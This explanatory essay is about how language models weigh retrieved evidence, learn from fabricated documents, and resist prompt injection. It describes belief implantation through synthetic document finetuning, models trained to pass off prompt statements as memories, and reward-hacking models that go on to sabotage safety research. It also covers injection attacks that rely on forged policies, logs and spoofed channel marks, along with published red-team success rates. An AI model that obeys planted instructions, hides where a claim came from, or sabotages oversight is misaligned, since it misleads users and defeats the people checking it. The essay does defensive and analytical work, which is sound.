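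DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) notes that companies can block known propaganda sites from a model's searches. This is a sensible precaution against Pravda, but it would not have stopped bixonimania, which appeared on ordinary blogging and preprint sites.

### When retrieved pages disagree

A search often returns both honest and false pages, and the model has to choose which to believe. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFACT, a dataset for testing how well models make this choice. It contains 611 yes-or-no questions based on published fact-checks, each with web pages that contradict one another. The models tested were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral, which are now old.

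One method has the model answer from each passage separately and then takes the majority answer. Ge and colleagues warn that this amplifies misinformation when false pages outnumber accurate ones. That must be true of any vote that gives every page equal weight, because one person can fabricate six pages and outvote a single accurate one.

Majority voting rejected almost all the true claims, even though it was right about 80% of the time, more often than most of the alternatives. The correct answer was "No" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a program that always answered "No" would also have scored 80%. On a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, voting scored 46 out of 100, while nearly every other method scored between 63 and 72. Pages that refuted the true claims may have been in the majority, or models may have answered "No" whenever a passage didn't address the question.

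Ge and colleagues then gave the models background on each source, taken from a website that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. They report that Llama 3.1 gained 10 points on the balanced measure. The benefit looks smaller in comparisons of the same prompting method with and without the expert ratings, where the change for Llama 3.1 and Mistral ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of about 4. Background helped most when the model read it while answering. Using it beforehand to remove or demote pages helped less and sometimes made results worse, partly because the most credible page is not always the most relevant.

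Source background is still the right kind of evidence to add, because it comes from outside the documents and helps a model judge whether each source is credible. But a model can't use it to tell whether two credible outlets copied the same story, and a site that a hoaxer registered last week has no track record to check.

A model's prior knowledge does not reliably settle these conflicts, even when it is correct. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly without documents, then showed the models a passage edited to support a wrong answer. On one set of trivia questions, seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, switched to the wrong answer about 10% of the time when the instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge, and 22% of the time when the instructions made documents the primary source of truth. In a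 separate check on two small models, the document-first instruction also led to more switches from right to wrong answers, but it did not clearly help the models correct their earlier mistakes.

### True news that a model rejects

A model that relied on its memory over every document would resist these edits, but it would also reject true reports of changes since its training. In experiments by Metales and colleagues, for example, the small model phi4 rejected most legitimate updates to well-known facts.

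In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

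This happened partly because the models did not always read the relevant page. Across seven model set-ups given the same search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. In a more direct test with 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the relevant page itself, and none when the page was already in its context.

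However, Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its context, down from 16 without it. Walters and colleagues examined this model's internal computation on prompts that stated a footballer's old club as fact but also included a page naming the new one. In the cases the model got wrong, the page had influenced the computation, but not enough to change the answer. The new club was ahead at an intermediate stage, and the old club overtook it near the end.

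A model has to treat its memory as a report from the end of its training to weigh such evidence properly. Suppose there was a 7% chance that a company would change its chief executive between the end of training and the day of the question, and the model finds a news report that is 50 times as likely to appear if there has been a change as if there hasn't. The probability of a change should rise to 79%. A model that treats its memory as current, and so starts at 0.1%, would reach only 5%.

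### Telling a hoax from news

A hoax and a recent event can look alike to a model. In both cases, it finds a few pages that agree about something it did not learn in training, so it needs evidence from outside those pages to tell the two apart.

The date of the alleged event is the easiest thing to check. If a famous bridge had fallen before the model's training ended, the training text would almost certainly have mentioned it, so a model's lack of information about the collapse is strong evidence against the story. That lack is no evidence against a collapse that supposedly happened last week, and it is very weak evidence in the case of Kelmsworth, because the training text could easily have omitted a small-town accident from 1911.

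The model can also look for records that a hoaxer would struggle to create. Walters and colleagues checked their financial facts against filings with the American securities regulator and their drug facts against official labels. Someone who can publish a hundred web pages about a new chief executive can't easily add a filing to the regulator's database. Similarly, if bixonimania had been real, doctors with no connection to Osmanovic Thunström would have reported patients with it.

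Real news also tends to gain independent sources, whereas a hoax is mostly just copied. Other reporters find their own witnesses, and people with an interest in the matter confirm or deny the story. To find this evidence, the model should search for more than the claim itself. A search for "bridges in Kelmsworth" might return the page about someone crossing the bridge in 1920, which was far down the results of a search for the collapse.

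How much a failed check reveals about a story depends on how likely the check was to succeed if the story were true. Suppose a model gives each of two stories a 50% chance of being true. The first is about a new chief executive, and the model has a 95% chance of finding a filing if the story is true and a 1% chance if it is not. The second is about the Kelmsworth bridge collapse, and the model has a 10% chance of finding the county's repair accounts online if the bridge fell and a 0.1% chance if it did not.

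| Story | Probability if the model finds the record | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| New chief executive | 99% | 5% |
| Kelmsworth collapse | 99% | 47% |

Either record would nearly settle the matter. Without either, the model should reject the story about the company, but it has learned almost nothing about the bridge. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn chatbots when a query falls into a data void. Given such a warning about Kelmsworth, the model would know to give little weight to the lack of contrary pages and to describe the collapse as a claim made on a few pages of unknown origin.

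## Fabricated documents that a model is trained on

A model that retrieves the five Kelmsworth documents has them in its context and can look for signs of who wrote them. If a developer instead trains the model on the documents, the model later has only what it learned from them. It can't reread one to look for an anachronism or compare two for copied sentences.

Researchers sometimes deliberately train models on fabricated documents, for example to make a model believe during a safety test that nobody is testing it. Their usual method is synthetic document finetuning, further training on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. All the documents come from the same made-up claim, so the method directly tests how coherence without corroboration affects a model.

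### How to implant a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model reads the description and lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes drafts, and criticises and revises them.

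The researchers mix the 40,000 finished documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict all this text, much as in its original training. Without the ordinary pages, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Generating the documents for one claim costs about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

Someone who knew where these documents came from would count all 40,000 as one report.

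### How firmly the models held the claims

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried to instil the claims with a prompt placed before the conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one.

The first tests checked whether a model would use the claim without being asked about it. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompted and trained models applied most of the claims in these tasks.

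To test the models' belief in the claim, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained models usually kept it. Some trained models tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world, which came from the same source as the claim.

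Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues let another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (pieces of words) before answering, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. This is unsurprising, because longer reasoning adds no new evidence and can only expose contradictions, and documents based on a single description contain few.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It gave the same result for prompted models, even though they abandoned the claims when challenged, so this test shows little about how firmly a model holds a claim. The researchers used a stricter probe to look for any internal signal that separated implanted falsehoods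 from truths, including implanted truths. The table shows its results for 20 false claims in a smaller model.

| Class of claim | Example | Could the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
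| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

When a probe detects a fabrication, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The fabricated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe responded to this difference.

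Models also held the claims in the bottom row inconsistently in conversation. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In general, training worked better the more probable the model had found the claim beforehand. Prior knowledge therefore gives some protection against false claims in training, as it did in search for the Brooklyn Bridge but not for Kelmsworth.

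### Consistency mattered more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes such documents effective by starting with a poor set. The documents contradicted the description in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained giveaways such as unfilled name placeholders. Another model then revised them, focusing on one kind of fault at a time. Removing the inconsistencies and asserting the claim more directly each strengthened the implanted belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect.

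In a separate test, the researchers took the finished documents and replaced the people and institutions in them with famous real ones, believable invented ones, or none at all. None of these changes affected belief. The documents already worked well, so famous names had little room to increase belief, but removing every name could have weakened it and did not. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, though that revision also made the documents more generic.

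These documents had a single origin, so they did not meet Lewis's condition of independence. Their agreement still strengthened the model's belief, and how credible they looked had little effect.

When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from a wider range of instructions, models did about as well on direct questions and much better at applying the claim to related matters. This is a natural result of learning from varied documents, which connect the claim to more subjects. A model can therefore reason fluently from a claim in many different settings even when all the documents supporting it derive from one invention.

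Models usually began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked as well as training once on a large one. For one implausible claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

In these experiments, documents about one claim made up half of the training text, a share that a hoaxer posting pages on the web could never reach. The invented disease bixonimania appeared in about five documents, which is some further reason to think that chatbots found it by searching.

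### Warnings that get lost in training

Developers who can't remove fabricated documents from the training text may not be able to stop a model from believing them by labelling them instead. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on belief in other claims, even when it listed which parts were false. Yet models asked whether the documents were trustworthy easily spotted the notice and recognised that the documents were false.

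Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same thing with documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the story was false. Training on such documents raised a large Qwen model's average rate of belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, although models recognised the claims as false when they had the same documents in context. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* adds that the effect persisted when the documents were attributed to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Corrections that supplied the truth, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief more but still left the average rate at 39.9%.

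Some labels do reduce a model's belief in the text. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found in small follow-up experiments that crediting the text to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who denied it, reduced belief significantly more than a bare denial. Slocum and colleagues prevented belief altogether by training a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the model had learned the claim as part of a role, separately from what it normally treats as true.

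### Losing track of the source

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false statements and, for each one, wrote documents as if it were true. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to produce each document after seeing the matching statement in the tag, and tested it on statements it had never seen.

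They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the statement and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning named the prompt as the source. The original model scored close to zero on most tests because, when it went along with a false statement, it nearly always attributed the statement to the prompt. On simple questions, training changed the score as follows.

| Number of statements in training | Belief in unseen statements, with no mention of the prompt |
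|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

This score could rise because the model relies on the statements more often or because it attributes them less often. A smaller experiment measured these separately. The original model relied on 30% of the unseen statements and mentioned the source in about three-quarters of those answers. After training on 500 documents for each of 40 statements, it relied on 57% and mentioned the source in fewer than half of those answers.

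One test statement was that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the trained model began its reasoning with "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". The model could have traced the claim to its prompt, which contained the statement, but presented it as a memory.

Trained models also invented support for the statements. Given one sentence about a non-existent economic theorem, a Llama model described its history, the handbook that codified it and a successful use of it by the US Federal Reserve in 1937. A person who read only this answer would find several details that fit together, all based on one false sentence. If the answer were published, another model could retrieve it as a second source.

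Sutradhar and Roger counted mentioning the prompt as a failure for their purpose, but it would be the most useful part of the answer for someone who wants to know whether the Kelmsworth bridge fell, because a reader who sees "according to the text I was given" knows what to check. The experiment shows that training can remove this habit from a small model, even for statements the training never covered, though it does not show that ordinary training does this by accident.

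The effect also had limits. Models still attributed statements to their source more often when the statements were about events that happened after the models' training ended. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the models had no earlier knowledge of these events. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, relied on about 90% of the unseen statements, but at most 20% of the time it did so without mentioning the prompt. It had learned to follow the tag while still identifying where the statements came from.

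### True and false statements together

In these experiments, the new training data contained few true documents to contradict the fabricated ones. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the mix of true and false documents. They chose 52 well-established facts, such as the name of the object that hockey players hit, and gave each a plausible false alternative ("ball" for "puck"). They then continued training Qwen2.5 models on rewordings of both versions, in styles such as news reports, encyclopedias and forums, and changed only the share that were false.

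Typically, 25% to 35% of the models' answers matched neither version. The last column excludes these answers, assuming they made up 30% of the total throughout.

| False share of the training statements | False answers | False answers among those that matched either version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The share of clear answers that were false roughly followed the share of training statements that were false. The models started with knowledge of many of these facts, and each false version was a single invention reworded many times, but neither gave the true versions much of an advantage.

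The percentages describe all the questions together, so 43% does not mean that a model was 43% confident in each falsehood. Individual preferences tended to stay stable for a long time and then flip abruptly.

These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and their new training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. The result may not carry over to a large model trained on the same statements mixed in with billions of unrelated pages. If it does carry over, data voids matter as much in training as in search.

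### Learning which sources to trust

A model could resist repeated falsehoods if it learned during training which sources tend to be right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that this can happen, at least on a small scale.

Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and represented two sources by random strings of letters. In the first stage of training, the first source's statements about who an alias stood for always matched the rest of the training text, and the second source's never did. If the first source identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, for example, the questions and answers about xyz described a queen. In the second stage, the model was trained on new statements from both sources, with no questions and answers to check them against. It still learned more from the source that had been right before.

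The difference was small, and it disappeared when the first stage gave the two sources equally good records. When a source's record was 95% accurate, the source's identity influenced the model more than whether a particular statement matched the other text. In one test, the model absorbed statements from a completely new source even better than those from the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

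This is a more sensible way to learn than counting statements, but the model may not retain which source it relied on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to tell, from the model's internal activity as it answered a question, which source had identified the alias. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the source in each statement, but with their standard word order it did no better than chance. In that case, the source had affected how much the model learned but seems to have left no record the model could use later.

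How much a model learns to trust a source also depends on what it uses to judge the source's record. In these experiments, a source was reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text, which the experimenters controlled. A hoaxer who writes both a source and the pages that confirm it could earn that source the same trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model through "consistent-seeming support".

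Their result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that famous names and institutions made no difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each source a perfect or worthless record over many examples, which is a much stronger signal than a famous name in a fabricated document, and even then the effect was small.

### Acting on a claim and believing it

So far, "belief" has meant that a model uses a claim and defends it. A sceptic could object that the model has only learned to talk as if the claim were true.

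Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models with a model they had told to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model answered ordinary questions in line with the claim but did badly at maintaining it when asked to scrutinise its answers. The trained models mostly maintained it, even when told to stop any acting.

Sutradhar and Roger looked inside their models for signs of acting. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false statement than when it was empty. In the trained model, false statements produced them about as rarely as true ones did. Sutradhar and Roger were more cautious about a further round of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, because this might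 teach a model to hide the source without changing what it believes.

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Earlier researchers had found that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling a model during this training that cheating is acceptable largely prevents the unrelated misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny reasoned that a model that already believed cheating was acceptable should not need to be told, so they first trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests.

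The model passed the usual tests of belief, including debate. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A claim that the model endorsed in conversation did not guide what it learned next, although the same claim worked when given as an instruction.

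Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. Documents that introduced a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, did shape how the model behaved after it learned to cheat. "Cheating is acceptable" is also closer to a value than to a fact. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model has fully absorbed a claim that contradicts its earlier training, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has absorbed an invented bridge collapse.

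We should also not hold implanted beliefs to a higher standard than ordinary ones. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. If a belief only counts as one when it survives such pressure, then much of what this model appeared to know would not count either.

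Xu and colleagues propose judging a belief by whether the model also answers related questions correctly. Answers with more of this support were more stable. In one comparison, misleading context lowered accuracy by 17.6% for the best-supported answers and by 28.8% for the worst-supported. But training on varied fabricated documents gives a false claim the same kind of support, because the model also learns a set of related falsehoods. Coherence among a model's answers can therefore show how firmly it holds a claim without showing whether the claim is true.

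Whether an implanted claim counts as a belief therefore depends partly on the claim. The gravity claim fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement because the model accepts it in one setting and rejects it in another. Plausible claims about particular events meet most of the proposed tests for belief, but fail the test of being true.

Someone asking about Kelmsworth gets an equally wrong answer either way, but the remedy differs. A model that is only following its prompt will often acknowledge this when told to answer from its training. A model trained on thousands of documents about the collapse would probably repeat the story and add details, so the person would have to look for the county's repair accounts.

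## Prompt injection and documents that vouch for their own authority

The fabricated documents in the last two sections made false claims, but documents can also contain instructions. These matter most when the reader is an AI agent, a model that can send email, run programs or make payments for its user. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to direct a model, without the authority to do so, through text in material the model reads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, calls an injection direct when the attacker is the person typing to the model, and indirect when the attacker wrote something the model reads during its work, such as a web page or an email.

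A hostile author can therefore try to assert a false fact or claim the right to give orders. Enough evidence can make even a strange factual claim believable, but surrounding an order with true statements does not give its author the authority to issue it. For example, a web page's author might correctly describe a folder of old files as useless and instruct any agent reading the page to delete them, despite having no authority over those files.

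When one party wrote all the text, its coherence supports neither the truth of its claims nor the writer's authority. Five planted pages about a bridge collapse are no stronger evidence than a single statement from the person who wrote them. Similarly, if someone writes a message claiming to be an administrator and a second document confirming the appointment, the two together carry only the authority that person already had.

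Attackers can also get an agent to do something harmful without giving it an order. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested this with 90 cases in which planted text interferes with a task the agent is already doing. In some versions the text was meant to change the agent's objective, as an order is. In others it misrepresented the rules for a decision, the available actions or the current state of affairs. Without a defence, attacks on the objective succeeded less often than the others. The paper therefore defines injection by authority instead of wording, so planted text counts as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. For example, an agent may use a stranger's web page to check the weather, but not to decide which bank account to pay.

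### An email, a policy and a log

Suppose Kelmsworth council has an agent that reads its email and pays its contractors. An email under the treasurer's name instructs the agent to send £40,000 for bridge repairs to a new account, and states that the treasurer has approved the change. An attached policy includes a rule that the treasurer may change payment details by email, and an attached log records the approval at 9:14 that morning.

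Suppose 20% of emails like this are genuine. An attacker who can write the email can also write the attached policy and log. If attackers and honest treasurers are equally likely to include them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the request is genuine stays at 20%. An agent that instead treated the policy and the log as two independent confirmations, each three times as likely to appear with a genuine request as with a fraudulent one, would multiply the odds by 9 and reach 69%.

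The ratio could easily be lower. People with real authority rarely attach proof of it to routine requests, whereas an attacker has good reason to. If 10% of genuine requests and 40% of fraudulent ones include such attachments, the attachments are evidence of fraud.

The agent can instead check the council's payment system, where only the treasurer can record an approval. Suppose it would find an approval for 95% of genuine requests and 0.1% of fake ones, because attackers occasionally also steal the treasurer's password.

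| What the agent learns besides the email | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the request is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20% |
| Attachments that attackers and treasurers include equally often | 1 | 20% |
| Attachments that attackers include four times as often | 0.25 | 6% |
| An approval in the payment system | 950 | 99.6% |
| No approval in the payment system | 0.05 | 1% |

The entry in the payment system might match the attached log word for word, but it is 950 times as strong as evidence because an attacker can hardly ever put it there. By the same reasoning, phoning the number at the bottom of the email would be useless, since the attacker chose it. The agent needs to call a number that the council already had.

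Attackers can also split an attack across several inputs, sometimes delivered at different times, so that it works only once the agent combines them (*The Devil is in the Context*, 2026). If the policy had been in a shared folder for a week before the email came, it would look much more like independent confirmation, but whether it was independent would depend on who could write to that folder.

### Authority by channel

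The main principle behind current defences is that a text's authority comes from the channel it arrives through, not from its content. *SoK* draws this principle from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. By default, text from a lower-authority channel must not override an instruction from a higher-authority one, however official the text sounds.

An instruction hierarchy ranks the channels by authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) summarises the Model Spec's ranking, which puts root instructions first, followed by system, developer and user instructions. By default, tool results, including web pages and files the model opens, have no authority to instruct it. Anthropic gives its Claude models a related ranking but says explicitly that it is not strict. There is no common standard, and companies disagree about details such as how much authority a model's earlier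 messages should have.

A hierarchy is hard to enforce because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. The software around the model has to mark which parts came from where, and attackers can imitate the marks. *SoK* calls this structural spoofing. The attacker formats planted text so that it seems to come from a channel with more authority, much as the forged log used a timestamp to seem genuine.

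*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes four ways to separate data from commands:

- Spotlighting transforms untrusted text before the model reads it, so that it cannot pass for an instruction.
- StruQ puts instructions and data into separate structured channels, and its developers train the model to obey only the first.
- Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to put higher-ranked instructions first when instructions conflict.
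- SecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that carry out the authorised task over responses that follow an injected instruction.

All four defenses reduce the chance that a model obeys planted text, but none removes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that hierarchy training still relies on the model to enforce the hierarchy itself. A model that can mistake an attacker's text for a command can also misjudge how much authority that text has.

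*APEX* (2026) points out that screening documents for suspicious instructions relies on hostile text differing from harmless text, and an attacker can phrase an injection as ordinary material for the task. In the council's case, a plain invoice with the wrong account number would be enough. Screens also block harmless text by mistake. To measure how often this happens, the PIGuard project, which developed one such screen, released a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

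### Checks outside the model

A program outside the model can refuse an action however convinced the model is. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), each agent works under a grant, a digitally signed list of what it may do, and the program checks every proposed action against it. Emails, web pages and messages from other agents can influence what the agent proposes, but they cannot alter the grant, and a forged grant fails the signature check. The paper proves that every action that passes the program's check against the grant is one the grant allows, whatever these materials contain, so the guarantee does not depend on the agent recognising which text is an instruction.

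If the council's grant covers 40 listed accounts and payments up to £5,000, the payment requested in the fraudulent email breaks both limits. However, the theorem does not ensure that the agent chooses well among permitted actions, so a false invoice could still lead it to pay the wrong listed contractor. *Beyond Instruction Override* found that checks on which tools an agent may use can miss attacks that use a tool the task needs. It suggests checking each important detail of an action separately, so that a detail such as an account number can come only from a source authorized to set it.

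That requires tracking where each detail came from, which is difficult once a model has processed it. *APEX* notes that a label of origin has to survive the model's summarising and rephrasing. Some systems have a second model reconstruct each detail's origin afterwards, but that model has to read the injection too. One defence avoids labels by running the agent again on the same documents without the user's request. If the agent proposes the same action both times, the documents must have prompted it.

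### How often attacks still succeed

Anthropic and OpenAI both had Gray Swan test their models and published the results in September 2026. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents and keeps the attacks that work on many models. The attacks try to make an agent do serious harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a 1.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, based on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI submitted a version with its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its defences against injection but kept other filters running.

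OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI built those tests with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also used in training, so Astra may resist unfamiliar attacks less often.

Anthropic warns that any fixed set of attacks can give false reassurance, so it also tested Fable 5.1 against attacks developed to get past Claude models. In the first three rows of the table, Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. In the last row, the attacks came from tests on an older Claude model, with 10 attempts per scenario.

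| Agent's task | Successful attempts without injection defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 57% | 13% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.6% | 0% |

The defences are mostly classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browsing, another classifier can block the agent's actions. With the defences on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt.

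The coding figures also partly reflect a different model. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened for about 64% of requests in the stronger attacker's test, and all the successful attacks came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a successful attack, but these may have been easier because the filter determined which requests it received. Still, users get the combined system, in which the cybersecurity filter increased the risk from prompt injection.

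A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If each email had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about one in a thousand would succeed. But the agents may all run the same model, and then most emails would fail against every agent while a few would work against nearly all of them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so these figures are one version old.

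Models can also read unauthorised instructions without following them. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a computer with a simulated message board whose posts urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts in 52%, while GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none.

### Advice that should count for nothing

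A model ought to be able to discount a document if the surrounding text already includes a warning that its source is unreliable. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured whether small models do this. They gave the models four-choice exam questions, adding a sentence in which a professor, a friend or the user's dog favoured one answer, not necessarily the right one. They ran each question hundreds of times to measure how much the sentence changed the odds that the model would choose that answer.

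In one experiment, the adviser was a predictor with a stated accuracy *r*, which otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. The likelihood ratio is calculated as it was for the witnesses who accused Smith, with three wrong answers in place of nine innocent suspects:

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At an accuracy of 25%, the level expected from guessing, the ratio is 1 and the advice should have no effect. Guo and colleagues report the average shifts as logarithms. The next table converts them into the factor by which each model multiplied the odds.

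| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

Advice no better than chance raised the share of runs in which the model gave the suggested answer from 49% to 72% for Gemma and from 49% to 85% for Qwen. Qwen responded almost correctly to a predictor with 95% accuracy, but only because it overreacted to every predictor. Gemma hardly distinguished between good and bad predictors. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor called it wrong, so they could use negative advice when it was explicit.

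Guo and colleagues then placed the advice inside an excerpt labelled as coming from an external question-and-answer page. In half of these tests, they added a warning outside the excerpt that the excerpt was untrusted and the model should not rely on its answer. Nearly all the suggested answers in this experiment were wrong.

| Model and adviser in the excerpt | Multiplier without a warning | With a warning |
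|---|---|---|
| Gemma, professor | 37 | 7.8 |
| Gemma, dog | 24 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, professor | 39 | 5.6 |
| Qwen, dog | 7.5 | 2.7 |

The warning helped a lot, but the models still moved towards the suggested answer. They also still gave the professor more weight than the dog, although the only evidence of a professor was a word in the untrusted excerpt, which anyone could have written.

Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds by about 1.5 on average. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the hint as an instruction, which instruction hierarchies are meant to prevent. Training may be one cause. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a tiny model for following hints from two sources, it also learned to follow the uninformative one.

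These models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used stated correlations between reports almost perfectly. For small models, though, a warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for a check outside the model.

### When the unusual instruction is genuine

An agent could avoid indirect injection by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document, but then it couldn't follow a recipe or an installation guide. Users often want agents to follow such instructions. Suppose the council's engineer asks the agent to carry out the steps in a contractor's handover note. One step is to switch off the sensors that monitor the bridge overnight. This looks like sabotage, but the contractor does need to replace the sensors' batteries.

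The engineer gave the note some authority by pointing the agent to it. *The Devil is in the Context* holds that such delegated authority is limited by the user's task and the governing policy, and that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction it contains. The agent can therefore follow the note on how to do the handover, but should not leave the bridge unmonitored on the note's authority alone, however carefully the contractor explains the reason.

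Before acting, the agent can check whether this is the file the engineer meant and who has been able to edit it. It can also check whether the council's rules state who can switch off safety equipment, and whether a maintenance calendar that only staff can edit shows the battery replacement. If it is still unsure, it can ask the engineer, quoting the step and naming the file it came from. If it asked only about "completing the handover", the engineer could approve the step without noticing it. In the meantime, the agent can do the other steps and leave the sensors on.

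How certain the agent needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. In the payment example, an approval in the council's system left a 0.4% chance of fraud. On a payment of £40,000, that is an expected loss of about £168, so it is worth phoning the treasurer if the call costs £20 of staff time and reliably exposes fraud. On a payment of £500, the expected loss is about £2, so the agent should pay without calling.

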